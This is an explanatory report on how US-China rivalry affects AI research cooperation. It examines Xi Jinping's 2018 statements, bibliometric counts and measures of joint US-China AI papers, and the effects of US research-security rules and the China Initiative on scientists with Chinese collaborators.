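# US-China competition in AI and international cooperation on basic research

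## What Xi Jinping said in 2018 and what counts as cooperation

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI) research, and they compete for skilled people, computer chips, customers and military advantage. AI research is also very international. Researchers share their findings openly online, build on software that strangers wrote, and often publish with colleagues abroad. Chinese AI research developed within that system. Gregory Allen's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, cites a Tsinghua University study which found that more than half of China's AI papers were written jointly with researchers in other countries. Rivalry between the two governments could reduce this exchange, but it could also increase parts of it, since a country that wants to get ahead has reasons to recruit partners and show off its work.

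In September 2018 Xi Jinping, China's president and the head of its Communist Party, said China was ready to work with other countries on AI. Six weeks later he told the Party's top officials that China must keep the core technologies of AI in its own hands. The September statement was vaguer than an offer of joint basic research, and judging whether competition spoiled the offer requires knowing what it was.

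### Two texts, six weeks apart

Xi made the offer in a letter to the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, which opened in Shanghai on 17 September with participants from nearly 40 countries and regions. Li Qiang, then the Party's secretary for Shanghai, read it aloud. According to *China willing to share opportunities in digital economy* (2018), an English report by the state news agency Xinhua, Xi wrote that AI raised new problems in law, security, employment, ethics and governance, and that dealing with them required deeper international cooperation. He wrote that China was ready to work with other countries to promote development, safeguard security and share the results, and he named technical exchange, data sharing and application markets as areas for cooperation.

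Basic research is missing from that list. The nearest thing to it is the promise to share results, but the Chinese phrase is ambiguous. China Daily's *习近平致信祝贺2018世界人工智能大会开幕* (2018), which prints the Chinese beside the English, gives it as 共享成果, and *chengguo* can mean either a scientist's findings or the fruits of a success. Bloomberg's *China Calls for Borderless Research to Promote AI Development* (2018) uses the second sense, sharing the benefits of AI. In a letter sent the same day to a conference on science literacy in Beijing, Xi used the more specific phrase "scientific results" (科学成果), as Xinhua's *国家主席习近平向世界公众科学素质促进大会致贺信* (2018) records. Shanghai's economic commission (SHEITC) gave a fuller summary of the AI letter in *President Xi Jingping sent a congratulatory letter* (2018), which ties the offer to the opportunities of the digital economy. That suggests trade more than laboratory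 research.

On 31 October Xi spoke about AI again, this time to the Politburo, the two dozen or so officials at the top of the Party. The Politburo holds regular study sessions at which an expert lectures and Xi then speaks, and the published summaries show lower officials what the leadership wants. Gao Wen of Peking University gave the lecture at this session. DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese technology policy, published the official account in English as *Translation* (2018). Xi described AI as a way for China to gain the initiative in global competition over science and technology. He asked for stronger research on fundamental theory, urged scientists to charge into the "no man's land" ahead of the technological frontier, and wanted China in the front ranks of AI theory. He said critical and core AI technologies must be "firmly grasped in our own hands". The account does not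 mention working with other countries.

Xi spoke to his own officials about basic research as a task for China, and to foreigners about cooperation, mostly on markets, data and rules. The difference in audience explains some of this. Congratulatory letters are short and polite, and a summary of a closed meeting leaves things out, so an omission from either is weak evidence. Still, anyone who followed Chinese official media in English got a lopsided view, because, according to DigiChina's editors, those outlets gave considerably less detail about the Politburo session in English than in Chinese.

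### Who asked for research across borders

Xi came closest to the subject on 28 May 2018, when he addressed China's academies of sciences and engineering. A Party journal printed part of the speech three years later as *Strive to Become the World's Primary Center for Science* (Xi, 2021). In it, Xi called basic research the source of the whole scientific system and admitted that China's shortcomings in it were still obvious. Later in the speech, he told the scientists that China could not innovate behind closed doors. He wanted China to open its national research programmes further, join and lead large international science projects, and encourage its scientists to start their own. The Chinese Academy of Sciences publicly reported his call for deeper international cooperation in 2018.

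Large international science projects are mostly basic research, so this was real support for cooperating on it. But Xi was talking about science in general. The shared problems he listed were food, energy, health and climate change. He mentioned AI elsewhere in the speech, among the technologies behind a new industrial revolution. He also presented cooperation as a way for China to pursue independent innovation from a higher starting point. Xi is not known to have offered other countries joint basic research on AI in 2018. If he did, it was most likely in his speeches at that year's G20, APEC or BRICS summits.

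The appeal for AI research across borders came from Vice-Premier Liu He, who spoke in Shanghai on the day of Xi's letter and was also China's chief negotiator in the trade dispute with Washington. He said through a translator that "cross-national and cross-discipline cooperation is inevitable". The word "borderless" seems to be Bloomberg's own, since it appears in the headline and the reporter's summary but not in any quotation from Liu. Dai reported in *China urges AI elites to unite in ‘global village’* that Liu invited foreign companies into China's "immense market" and asked for intensive collaboration between companies and between research institutes, the closest anyone in Shanghai came to proposing joint science.

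Liu spoke about basic research much as Xi had in October. The SHEITC summary lists it among China's own next tasks, alongside infrastructure and training. The China Daily article *Nation aims to boost AI to benefit world* (He Wei, 2018) quotes Liu's promise to encourage "zero to one" original research and links his call for cross-border collaboration to the ethical and legal questions AI raises.

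### How people read the offer at the time

Fourteen months earlier, the State Council, China's cabinet, had taken a much harder tone. Its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), described AI as a new focus of international competition. China was to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025, and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The State Council conceded that China still lacked major original results in basic theory and core algorithms.

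The trade war then began, and the United States restricted the supply of American chips and other parts to ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. ZTE went from profit to near bankruptcy. Bloomberg reported that China's leaders struck a gentler tone in Shanghai and called for cooperation because the affair had exposed how much the country depended on American technology. A Reuters story carried by Lincoln Daily News, *U.S. tech giants eye AI key to unlock China push* (2018), also contrasted Liu's speech with the previous year's talk of a "competitive edge".

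Allen made four trips to China in the second half of 2018 to meet officials, military researchers and executives. He concluded in his CNAS report that China's leaders wanted to keep their access to foreign technology in the short term and become independent of it in the long term. He thought the goal was old but the ban on ZTE had made it urgent. His best evidence was a lecture to China's legislature that November, translated in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (Tan, 2018). Tan Tieniu, a senior official of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the legislators that the ban proved the need for core technologies that China itself controlled.

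Does that make the offer insincere? Allen considered a related question, whether Chinese officials meant what they said about avoiding an AI arms race, and declined to call them liars. States often lament arms races while taking part in them. The strongest sign of bad faith he found was a Chinese paper to the United Nations in April 2018, which supported a ban on lethal autonomous weapons but defined them so narrowly that the ban would have been useless. *Why the US Should Join China in Future-Proofing AI Technology*, a commentary from CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University, describes the two countries as mutually dependent, since the United States is strong in semiconductors and universities and China has a huge user market. On this account, China would prefer partnership unless the United States forced a split. The commentary is advocacy, but the dependence it describes was real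 enough, and American firms took the welcome seriously. Microsoft and Amazon both announced new Shanghai laboratories at the conference.

The State Council's 2017 plan stressed competition, but it also invited foreign companies and institutes to open research centres in China and called for international joint research centres, which doesn't fit well with the idea of a sudden softening. Openness was part of China's method for catching up from the start. A university alliance that included the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Tsinghua launched at the conference in Shanghai, where Tang Xiao'ou, founder of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, openly described it as part of a push to close China's gap in top talent and so achieve supremacy in AI.

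The offer could still be genuine, since a country can want joint work for selfish reasons and still do its share. But those reasons suggest that the offer would lose its appeal to China once it needed foreigners less, and to the United States once American officials decided they were paying for a rival's progress.

Xi has since kept the same division between cooperation and self-reliance. At the Politburo's next AI session, in April 2025, he called for broad international cooperation, by which he meant governance rules, technical standards and help for poorer countries, and he placed basic research under self-reliance (*At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo*, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, 2025). In April 2026 he gave a speech on strengthening basic research at home (China Daily, 2026), and a few months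 later he told that year's Shanghai conference that AI should be a global effort (Ng and Chan, *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*, 2026).

### What counts as cooperation

Basic research aims at general knowledge, and researchers normally publish it. Working out why a neural network can handle data it wasn't trained on is basic research, while adapting that network to read X-rays for a hospital chain is development. The two can be hard to separate, especially in AI, where research can be general enough to publish and still worry a rival government. The State Council's 2017 plan calls for basic theory "with clear applied objectives", and Allen described a Chinese military institute, founded in early 2018, whose staff did basic research on machine learning for robotics and swarm networking.

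Cooperation includes both collaboration and coordination. Collaboration is joint work, as when a researcher at MIT and another at Tsinghua design an experiment together and sign the same paper. Coordination is separate work towards an agreed goal. The Human Genome Project was largely coordination, with laboratories in six countries, including China and the United States, each sequencing its own share. *The Global Artificial Intelligence Academic Alliance Initiated by HIT is Established* (Liu, 2018) credits the Harbin Institute of Technology with initiating the university alliance launched in Shanghai. That alliance would count as cooperation whether its members wrote papers together or only agreed on what each would study.

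By these definitions, most of what Xi proposed in his letter was coordination on law, ethics and security, along with a good deal of trade. He offered collaboration on basic research only implicitly, if at all, in the phrase "technical exchange".

Both terms leave out a large category, the open sharing of research. When a laboratory posts a paper or releases a trained model for anyone to download, scientists in a rival country can use it without an agreement or even an introduction. This sharing does much of what people expect cooperation to do, and it can continue after personal ties have ended.

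Cooperation here covers at least four things: joint work between Americans and Chinese, open sharing, each country's research ties with the rest of the world, and official agreements. Competition can push these in opposite directions. If an American professor, afraid of trouble with a funding agency, drops a Chinese co-author who then finds a new partner in Singapore, US-China collaboration falls but China's international collaboration doesn't change. A company that is behind may give its model away to win users. Governments may start talking because the rivalry frightens them, and in July 2018 Fu Ying, a senior Chinese legislator, argued that countries should cooperate to head off the threat from AI. In Bloomberg's interpretation, the ZTE affair made Chinese leaders speak more warmly of working together, while Tan took it as a reason to depend less on foreigners.

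Comparing today's figures with those from 2018 shows whether cooperation rose or fell, but not whether competition caused the change. Since then, Chinese universities have grown stronger, a pandemic closed borders for a time, and AI research has expanded almost everywhere. These changes would have affected the figures even without any rivalry. Joint papers could even become more common while competition kept them well below the level they would otherwise have reached.

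## Counting joint AI papers by US and Chinese researchers

Joint papers are the best place to look for an effect of competition on collaboration because they leave a record. Journals and conferences print each author's affiliation, and databases collect this information, so anyone can search for papers with at least one author at a US institution and one at a Chinese institution. This method misses scientists who trade ideas for years without publishing together. It can also overstate collaboration, as when a visiting student puts a Beijing address on a paper written almost entirely by researchers in Pittsburgh. Still, the record goes back decades, and there is no comparable record of informal conversations or shared code.

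Published figures on US-China AI collaboration appear to conflict. Depending on the source, collaboration peaked in 2019, fell in 2021 or rose in 2021, and the number of joint papers at one large AI conference was still rising in 2025. Some of the differences arise because databases cover different papers, and much of the rest because researchers divide the number of joint papers by different totals.

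### Count, share and intensity

The simplest measure is the number of joint papers published each year. But AI papers of nearly every kind have become more common, so the number can rise even as ties weaken.

The share of AI papers written jointly by US and Chinese researchers depends on which country's total is used. According to *Artificial Intelligence Publication Output and International Collaboration*, by NCSES, the US government's statistics office for science, US and Chinese researchers wrote 13,631 AI articles together between 2003 and 2022, more than any other pair of countries. These were about 10% of the 133,601 articles with American authors and 5% of the 274,096 with Chinese authors.

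Collaboration intensity adjusts the number of joint papers for each country's total output. It is the number of joint papers divided by the geometric mean of the two national totals (the square root of their product). In a hypothetical case where joint papers double from 1,000 to 2,000 while American output grows by half and Chinese output grows ninefold, collaboration intensity falls by about 46%.

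| Invented figures | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Joint papers | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| All US papers | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| All Chinese papers | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Joint papers as a share of US papers | 5% | 6.7% |
| Joint papers as a share of Chinese papers | 10% | 2.2% |
| Collaboration intensity | 7.1% | 3.8% |

In the earlier year, the geometric mean is the square root of 20,000 × 10,000, or about 14,100, so 1,000 joint papers give an intensity of 7.1%. In the later year, the geometric mean is about 52,000, so 2,000 joint papers give an intensity of 3.8%. The number of joint papers has doubled, but intensity has nearly halved. American papers are more likely than before to have a Chinese co-author, while Chinese papers are far less likely to have an American one.

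Intensity can fall in this example without anyone becoming warier of foreigners. To keep it at 7.1%, researchers in the two countries would have had to write about 3,700 joint papers, and Chinese co-authors would then have appeared on 12% of American papers instead of 5%. When one country's output grows much faster than the other's, intensity holds steady only if scientists in the slower country devote a growing share of their time to that partner. Still, an American looking for a collaborator in the later year has many more Chinese scientists to choose from, so it matters that joint papers haven't kept up. A fall in intensity is a reason to look for a cause, but it isn't evidence of any particular one.

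### ASPI's measure and its results

*US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, an analysis by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, uses collaboration intensity as its main measure. ASPI first weights each paper by how directly it connects two countries, based on the paper's total number of authors and the number from each of the two countries. A paper by one American and one Australian counts more towards US-Australian collaboration than a paper by the same two people and three Germans.

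Counting pairs of co-authors makes the logic easier to see. The two-author paper contains a single pair, and that pair joins the United States and Australia. The five-author paper contains ten pairs, only one of which does. Versions of this method, known as fractional counting, divide by slightly different totals, but they all shrink the weight as people from third countries join the team. ASPI adds up the weights for a year to get the collaboration score C(A,B), and then calculates intensity:

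I(A,B) = C(A,B) / √(R_A × R_B)

R_A and R_B are the two countries' total research outputs, which ASPI also counts in fractions. ASPI takes their geometric mean because the larger country would dominate an ordinary average.

This weighting sensibly counts a paper by forty people in six countries as very little US-China collaboration, whereas a raw count treats it the same as a paper by two people working closely together. But a score can fall because teams have grown. If a Chinese group grows from three members to eight and keeps the same American partner, each paper counts for less, even though the partnership is as close as ever.

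ASPI applied the method to more than 7 million papers in 74 technologies that it considers critical. The list includes AI but also fields such as nanomaterials, so the results describe technical research in general. US-China collaboration grew for decades, peaked in 2019 and then declined. American scientists took part in nearly half of China's international collaborations in 2016 and now take part in slightly more than a quarter. Adjusted for output, collaboration is drifting back towards its 2005 level. The United States is still China's largest research partner.

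The drop from a half to a quarter describes the mix of China's foreign partners, so it could happen even if every Chinese scientist kept every American co-author and found new ones elsewhere. The 2019 peak is stronger evidence of withdrawal, because ASPI found it in the weighted volume of joint work. That volume isn't divided by national output, so China's growth alone can't push it down.

ASPI attributes the decline partly to Western security policies and notes that it began around the same time as the China Initiative, a US Justice Department campaign against economic espionage that started in 2018. The timing suggests a link, but ASPI also found that China's research ties had been spreading rapidly to other countries since 2016, so some of the shift began two years before the campaign.

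### Why the AI figures for 2021 conflict

The most quoted counts of joint AI papers come from the AI Index, a yearly report by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), with data from Georgetown University's CSET. CSET counted each pair of countries once per paper, so a paper with four American and four Chinese authors is one US-China collaboration. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022) gave a total of 9,660 US-China collaborations for 2021, five times as many as in 2010 and 2.7 times the number between Britain and China. Feng (2022), in *US-China collaboration in AI papers drops amid ongoing tech war*, reported for the South China Morning Post that this was down from more than 10,000 in 2020.

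A year later, the decline no longer appeared. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) gave 10,470 joint papers for 2021, up 2.1%, the smallest yearly increase since 2010. ETO, a Georgetown project that runs an online tracker of AI research by country, found a rise of about 3%.

CSET had changed two things between the editions. It had waited longer to count the papers, because databases can take until the middle of a year to finish collecting the previous year's papers, and Stanford HAI had warned in a 2022 footnote that its 2021 totals might be too low. CSET had also begun to include papers written in Chinese, which it found with Chinese keywords.

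The 2021 figure was probably higher in the later edition mainly because late records had been added. That edition's rise of 2.1% to 10,470 implies about 10,250 joint papers in 2020, close to the "above 10,000" that Feng had reported from the earlier edition. The 2020 figure had hardly changed between editions, while the 2021 figure had grown by about 800 papers. Adding Chinese-language papers would have raised both years, but late records would mostly raise 2021. The fall that made headlines was therefore most likely an artefact of counting too early.

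Including Chinese-language papers lowered the US-China joint share of the world's AI publications for 2021 from 2.9% in the first edition to 2.1% in the next. The world total rose from 334,497 to 496,010, while joint papers rose only 8%, presumably because American and Chinese researchers who write together rarely do so in Chinese. A trend that combined shares from the two editions would therefore show a sharp drop that did not happen.

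ETO is part of CSET, so its figure is not an independent check. The revised numbers support only the modest finding that joint AI papers rose by 2% or 3% in 2021. ETO contrasted this with a finding by Japanese government analysts that joint US-China papers in all fields fell 5% that year, while international collaboration in general rose 7%. US-China collaboration held up better in AI than in science as a whole, which is odd for a field at the centre of the rivalry.

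Joint papers still declined relative to AI research overall, since the number of AI journal articles rose 14.8% in the same year. In the 2022 edition's data, though, world AI output roughly doubled between 2010 and 2021 while joint papers quintupled, so their share of the total more than doubled. Some of that growth came after the trade war had begun.

The definition of AI affects the count even more than timing or language does. NCSES found 13,631 joint articles over twenty years, while CSET found around 10,000 in 2021 alone, so NCSES evidently defined AI much more narrowly. Counts from different sources are therefore nearly useless for comparison, and only trends within a single source are very informative.

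### Counts since 2021

The AI Index's own US-China series can't be extended to the present with its current data. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has no US-China count in its section on publications. The report now uses data from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scientific work, and covers only English-language AI papers within computer science. It found about 258,000 of them for 2024, little more than half of CSET's total for 2021, though the field had grown. It credited 17.8% of the 2024 papers to China and 7.3% to the United States, and couldn't assign 39.3% to any country. The report attributes the jump in unassigned papers to changes in how the catalogue records authors. A US-China count from these data would miss joint papers whose authors have no listed country, so it would probably show a steep but false decline.

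The technology magazine WIRED avoided this difficulty by looking at a single conference, NeurIPS. It is one of the most prestigious in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data, and much of the work presented there is basic research. WIRED found that 134 of 4,497 papers in 2024 and 141 of 5,290 in 2025 had authors from both US and Chinese institutions. The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026) summarised the 2025 result as about 3%.

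The number of joint papers rose by 5% while the conference grew by 18%, so their share fell from 3.0% to 2.7%. With so few joint papers, that drop could easily be chance. Joint papers were about as rare in 2024 as in 2018, but the data don't cover the years between.

Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University who was communications chair for NeurIPS in 2025, said in The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) that from personal observation there were "very few, if any" collaborations between the two countries. The conference had 141 joint papers, but these were fewer than 3% of the total, so a researcher attending could have gotten that impression. Joint work grew little even though Chinese researchers became a much larger presence, overtaking Americans in the number of papers at NeurIPS in 2025, and there were many more possible partners.

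Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, covered more ground. They collected 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024 and sorted them into five subfields. In 2020 to 2024 the US-China pair accounted for about 12.4% of all international collaboration, the most of any pair. The figure was around 15% in web search and information retrieval, which is close to commercial products, and only about 8% in machine learning, which supplies general methods to the rest of AI. (These are shares of international collaboration, so they are naturally higher than WIRED's share of all papers.)

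The proportion of machine learning papers with authors from more than one country fell sharply in 2020 to 2024, while in computer vision it reached 40%. Li and colleagues suspect that worsening US-China relations are responsible. If they are right, competition has harmed collaboration most in the subfield closest to basic research.

But their evidence for this is thin. They cite the AI Index finding that joint papers grew by only 2.1% in 2021, which shows slow growth across AI as a whole, not a decline in machine learning. They also found papers through DOIs, the permanent identifiers that publishers assign to articles, which the big machine learning conferences have used unevenly. The three machine learning conferences they covered contributed 23,135 papers over 25 years, but WIRED counted 4,497 at just one of the three in 2024. Many papers are probably missing, and nobody knows whether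 joint papers are missing more often than others.

Li and colleagues also measured the proportion of co-author pairs that cross a border. In most subfields it peaked between 2010 and 2014, well before the trade war, and they again suggest that the decline reflects a cooling between the two countries. Bigger teams would produce the same pattern. If one member works abroad, two of the three pairs in a team of three are international, but only four of the ten pairs in a team of five are. In the subfield they call general AI, the average number of authors per paper rose from 2.5 in 2000 to 2004 to 4.5 in 2020 to 2024.

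The widest study of the whole period up to 2025 is by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), who analysed 1.4 million AI publications from the Web of Science, a large commercial database. They mapped countries as a network linked by joint papers and divided its history into four phases. Western countries led a network with one centre until 2009. China's rise created a second centre between 2010 and 2016. Collaboration peaked between 2017 and 2021, when political strain was already growing. Since 2022 the network has been in what they call "strategic bifurcation", with China publishing the most papers and the United States keeping more structural influence.

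Marina Zhang, the lead author, told The Wire China that US-China partnership in AI had peaked in 2019 and that the joint share had been declining in recent years. This seems to clash with CSET's rise in 2021. Both can be right if Zhang meant the partnership's size relative to everything else. The two databases also differ, since CSET's includes preprints, which researchers post online before peer review. Her account is the best available evidence that the relative decline continued to 2025. It is weaker evidence of the cause, because dividing the years into phases and naming the last one after a strategy describes a pattern without testing whether politics produced it.

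### Whether joint papers are better

A decline in joint papers matters more if the two countries do better work together. AlShebli, Memon and colleagues tested this in *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, using about 5.4 million AI papers from 2000 to 2021. They assigned each paper to the country of its last author, who usually runs the laboratory, and measured its impact by the citations it received in its first two years.

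Joint papers have larger teams, and Chinese-led ones come more often from top institutions, so AlShebli and colleagues compared each joint paper with papers of the same year, team size and last-author institution that had nobody from the other country. Chinese-led papers with American co-authors had more impact than the matched papers throughout the period. For American-led papers, a Chinese co-author made no difference in the first decade but brought a significant advantage in the last five years of the data. The advantage was larger in AI than in any of seven other areas of computer science.

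The advantage of joint papers may simply reflect stronger teams choosing to work together. AlShebli and colleagues partly ruled this out by comparing papers with the same last author, and the advantage remained, especially in recent years. That comparison accounts for differences between professors, but not for differences between one professor's projects. A professor will probably offer a colleague overseas an exciting idea rather than a routine one, and a busy star in another country will accept only invitations that look promising.

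Another problem with citations is that colleagues in both countries hear about a joint paper, and some will cite it because they know an author. AlShebli and colleagues checked for national favouritism by ignoring American citations to American-led papers and Chinese citations to Chinese-led ones. But an American-led paper with a Chinese co-author would still have kept all its citations from China, the ones the co-author is most likely to have brought in.

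They also looked at acceptance by five top AI conferences whose reviewers don't see the authors' names. Joint papers appeared there at higher rates too, which makes a pure popularity effect less likely. But they didn't match these papers by team size or institution, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether good teams select each other.

Joint papers seem to be better on average, and working together seems to explain some unknown part of the difference. If it explains most of it, each lost collaboration makes the science worse, but if the main reason is that abler researchers are more likely to collaborate, they will go on writing good papers with other people. Findings by AlShebli and colleagues tentatively suggest that the United States would suffer more from a split. Among the main partner countries they examined, American researchers' most cited work was with China, while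 China's papers with India, South Korea, Australia, Britain and Canada did better than its papers with the United States. The data end before large language models came to dominate the field, so the balance may be different now.

### Politics, the pandemic and China's growth

China's growth explains a good part of the fall in the relative measures. In 2025, 40% of articles published by the Association for Computing Machinery, a New York publisher and professional body, had corresponding authors working in China, twice the share in 2020, its director told The Wire China. Joint papers would have to grow as fast as China's total output to keep their share of it. The relative decline also began before the present rivalry. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) found in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* that joint AI papers rose between 2000 and 2021 but fell further behind what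 the two countries' output would predict, even though American universities were eager to work with China for most of that period.

Growth in Chinese research can also reduce the number of joint papers in a way that no ratio captures. In 2005, Chinese doctoral students often needed an American laboratory for equipment, advice and a route into the best conferences. Many students now have all of this at home, so they can write fewer papers with Americans without any action by either government.

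The effects of the pandemic are harder to separate from those of politics, because it began so soon after the 2019 peak. Border closures stopped visits and kept students at home, and joint papers often begin with a visit or a shared laboratory. The pandemic also disrupted AI conferences. Stanford HAI found that the number of AI conference papers peaked in 2019, the same year as US-China collaboration in ASPI's data, and was 20.4% lower in 2021. Some joint papers must have been lost when conferences were cancelled.

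The pandemic alone doesn't seem to explain the decline in collaboration. China reopened its borders in early 2023, but ASPI found no recovery in data that run to 2024, and Zhang and colleagues date the split in the network to 2022–2025. The pandemic could still have had a delayed effect, since a student who couldn't travel in 2021 isn't writing papers with an American supervisor in 2025. But the closures also cut China off from other countries, and ASPI found that China's research ties with Pakistan and Saudi Arabia grew while those with the United States shrank.

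The remaining part is specific to the two countries, and politics is the obvious candidate. A computer scientist at a leading American public university, whose research is all public, told The Wire China that he was very careful in dealing with Chinese colleagues because he feared unwanted scrutiny. Ren said that people worried even about giving talks at Chinese universities. Chinese policy may also have contributed. In 2020 China's science ministry began to encourage scholars to publish in Chinese journals and to give less importance to international ones. AlShebli and colleagues list this policy among the obstacles to joint work.

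Interviews can show that researchers are afraid, but not how many joint papers that fear has prevented. In AI, it is unlikely to have caused an outright collapse, given that the count was still growing slowly in 2021 and that joint papers at NeurIPS edged up in 2025. The loss would consist mostly of papers that nobody wrote, which are hard to detect in national totals. A better test compares American scientists affected by the new rules and investigations with similar scientists who were not.

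## US research-security rules and their effect on joint work

Many American professors pay for their research with federal grants, so the US government can influence whom they work with without banning anyone. Since 2018 it has done so mainly through research-security rules, which aim to stop foreign governments from gaining sensitive knowledge through universities and grants. Few of these rules forbid joint papers with colleagues in China, but they make such papers riskier for the Americans involved, and some have decided that the risk isn't worth it.

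### From a grant form to a lost co-author

Scientists who apply for federal grants have to list their other funding and any posts they hold elsewhere, including abroad, so that the agency can check for duplicate funding and conflicting duties. The consequences of leaving something out became much worse in 2018. That August Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, wrote an open letter asking universities to investigate foreign influence and undisclosed foreign money. Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, report that by July 2021 the investigations had covered at least 214 scientists at 93 institutions, and that 90% of the investigations involved China. Some of these scientists lost their grants or their jobs, and a few came under criminal investigation.

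In a hypothetical case, a computer scientist in Ohio writes papers with a colleague in Hangzhou. The colleague's university gives the Ohio scientist an honorary title, pays for a flight and names her on a Chinese grant. She may have to report all of this, under rules that keep changing. If she forgets something, an investigator could see either a busy person's mistake or an attempt to deceive the government. She would have none of this to report without a Chinese co-author, so ending the partnership is her safest choice, even though the partnership is legal and nobody has asked her to end it.

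Jia and colleagues interviewed twelve scientists, mostly senior people in the life sciences. The scientists said they could technically keep both their Chinese partners and their federal funding, but several felt they had to choose, because any reporting error might bring intense scrutiny and they had to keep consulting university administrators about the latest rules. Those who gave up the partnership often gave up a research topic too, because the equipment or students they relied on were in China. Two said they had done their best research with the colleagues they were now avoiding.

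For *Caught in the Crossfire*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at US universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% said they now wanted to avoid applying for them. Of the 445 respondents who intended to avoid applying, 84% feared legal liability for mistakes on forms, and 66% worried that having Chinese collaborators would put them under suspicion.

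New partnerships are the first to decline. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025) found in *Scientific Isolation* that after 2018, researchers in China became about 7% less likely to publish with a new or recent American co-author. They became slightly more likely to publish with one they had known for over five years, because old colleagues trusted each other enough to continue. But if new partnerships don't form, the loss grows as the old colleagues retire, so studies that only cover the years up to 2021 probably understate it.

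### The China Initiative

The best-known source of this fear is the Justice Department's China Initiative, which Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched in November 2018 to stop Chinese economic espionage. Yet only a small share of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. In many, prosecutors accused researchers of hiding Chinese appointments and income while receiving federal money. Andrew Lelling, a former US attorney in Boston, said there were fewer espionage cases because they take longer to investigate. Xie and colleagues estimate that about 150 academic scientists were openly investigated and that prosecutors charged about two dozen of them.

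The government's cases against academics went badly. By late 2021, APA Justice's *Watch Out for Unexplained Changes in the DOJ Online Report* listed 24 cases against academics and government scientists, nine of which had ended in acquittal or dismissal. APA Justice is an advocacy group, but it gives court file numbers. Robitzski's *Department of Justice Ends Controversial China Initiative* reports that in September 2022 a judge reversed three of the four convictions of Franklin Tao, a chemical engineer at the University of Kansas. An appeals court later overturned the fourth.

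Gang Chen, a former head of mechanical engineering at MIT, became the symbol of the China Initiative. After his arrest in January 2021, his laboratory closed and his research group dispersed. A year later prosecutors dropped every charge, conceding that they could no longer meet their burden of proof, according to the law firm Dechert's *Department of Justice "China Initiative" Dead in Name, Alive in Substance*. Chen has since moved from semiconductor research, which both governments consider strategic, to fluid dynamics. Other scientists will have noticed that he changed fields even though the charges were dropped.

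Matthew Olsen, the Justice Department's head of national security, ended the China Initiative in February 2022. In his speech, *Countering Nation-State Threats* (Olsen, 2022), he said that genuine security concerns had driven the cases, but that grouping them under one country's name had created a harmful perception of bias. He also acknowledged complaints that grant-fraud prosecutions were chilling science. His division would now supervise such cases itself and weigh whether the scientist had acted deliberately, whether the omission was material, and whether it was connected to national or economic security. Scientists who voluntarily corrected past omissions on grant forms would be less likely to face charges.

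In July 2025 members of the House of Representatives tried to revive the China Initiative through a spending bill. Universities and Asian American groups objected, and Congress had dropped the proposal by early 2026, according to Chemistry World's *Bid to resurrect US government's controversial 'China Initiative' fails*. Some lawyers think the substance of the Initiative has returned anyway. Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor, told a panel in 2026 that the United States was in the "era of China Initiative 2.0". Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious interest in the story, quoted him in *'China Initiative 2.0' Revival Risks Undermine U.S. Innovation* (2026), though he was speaking to an American scholars' group.

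### Comparing scientists with and without Chinese partners

To separate the effect of American policy from those of the pandemic and China's growth, researchers have compared scientists who had US-China ties before 2018 with similar scientists whose foreign partners were in other countries. Jia and colleagues made this comparison for American life scientists, and Aghion and colleagues made it for researchers in China. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, tracked the grants and research topics of American scientists.

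| Study | Scientists with ties | Comparison group | Change relative to comparison group | Fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 35,140 in the US with a Chinese co-author in 2010–2014 | 78,086 in the US with other foreign co-authors | Papers −2.1%, citations −10.1% | Medicine and life sciences |
| Aghion and colleagues | 23,662 in China who relied on US co-authors | 17,858 in China who relied on European co-authors | Papers about −1%, top-journal papers −9%, citations −6% | 16 fields, including computer science |
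| Li, Ma and colleagues | 6,926 in the US with at least three joint papers in 2009–2013 | 13,685 in the US with other foreign co-authors | Federal funding −17.5% | Science and engineering, including computing |

All three use a method called difference-in-differences. The researcher measures how much each group changed after 2018 and subtracts one change from the other:

effect = (after − before, with ties) − (after − before, without ties)

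Jia and colleagues found that the average logarithm of citations to medical papers fell by 0.97 for scientists with Chinese ties and by 0.88 for the others. Both averages fell because newer papers have had less time to collect citations. The difference of 0.09 means that scientists with Chinese ties lost about 9% of their citations relative to the others, or 10.1% after adjustment for ethnicity and earlier productivity.

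The comparison is valid only if the groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Jia and colleagues found that they did before 2018, and that the gap opened in 2019, a year before the pandemic. The loss was also larger in fields that depended more on NIH funding, which the pandemic wouldn't easily explain. Some of the later loss probably came from China's border closures, though. The method also can't show whether the affected scientists' papers got worse or other scientists became less willing to cite them.

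Aghion and colleagues found that researchers in China replaced their lost American co-authors with less accomplished ones from other countries. The fall in top-journal papers was four times what the Americans' share of the authorship would predict, which suggests that most of those papers may not have existed without them. This estimate is less reliable because the two groups compared followed similar trends before 2018 only after the researchers adjusted for factors such as field and past output, and a separate study with a similar design found a considerably smaller loss. Aghion and colleagues also treat all the restrictions of 2018 as one shock, so their result doesn't isolate the effect of the China Initiative.

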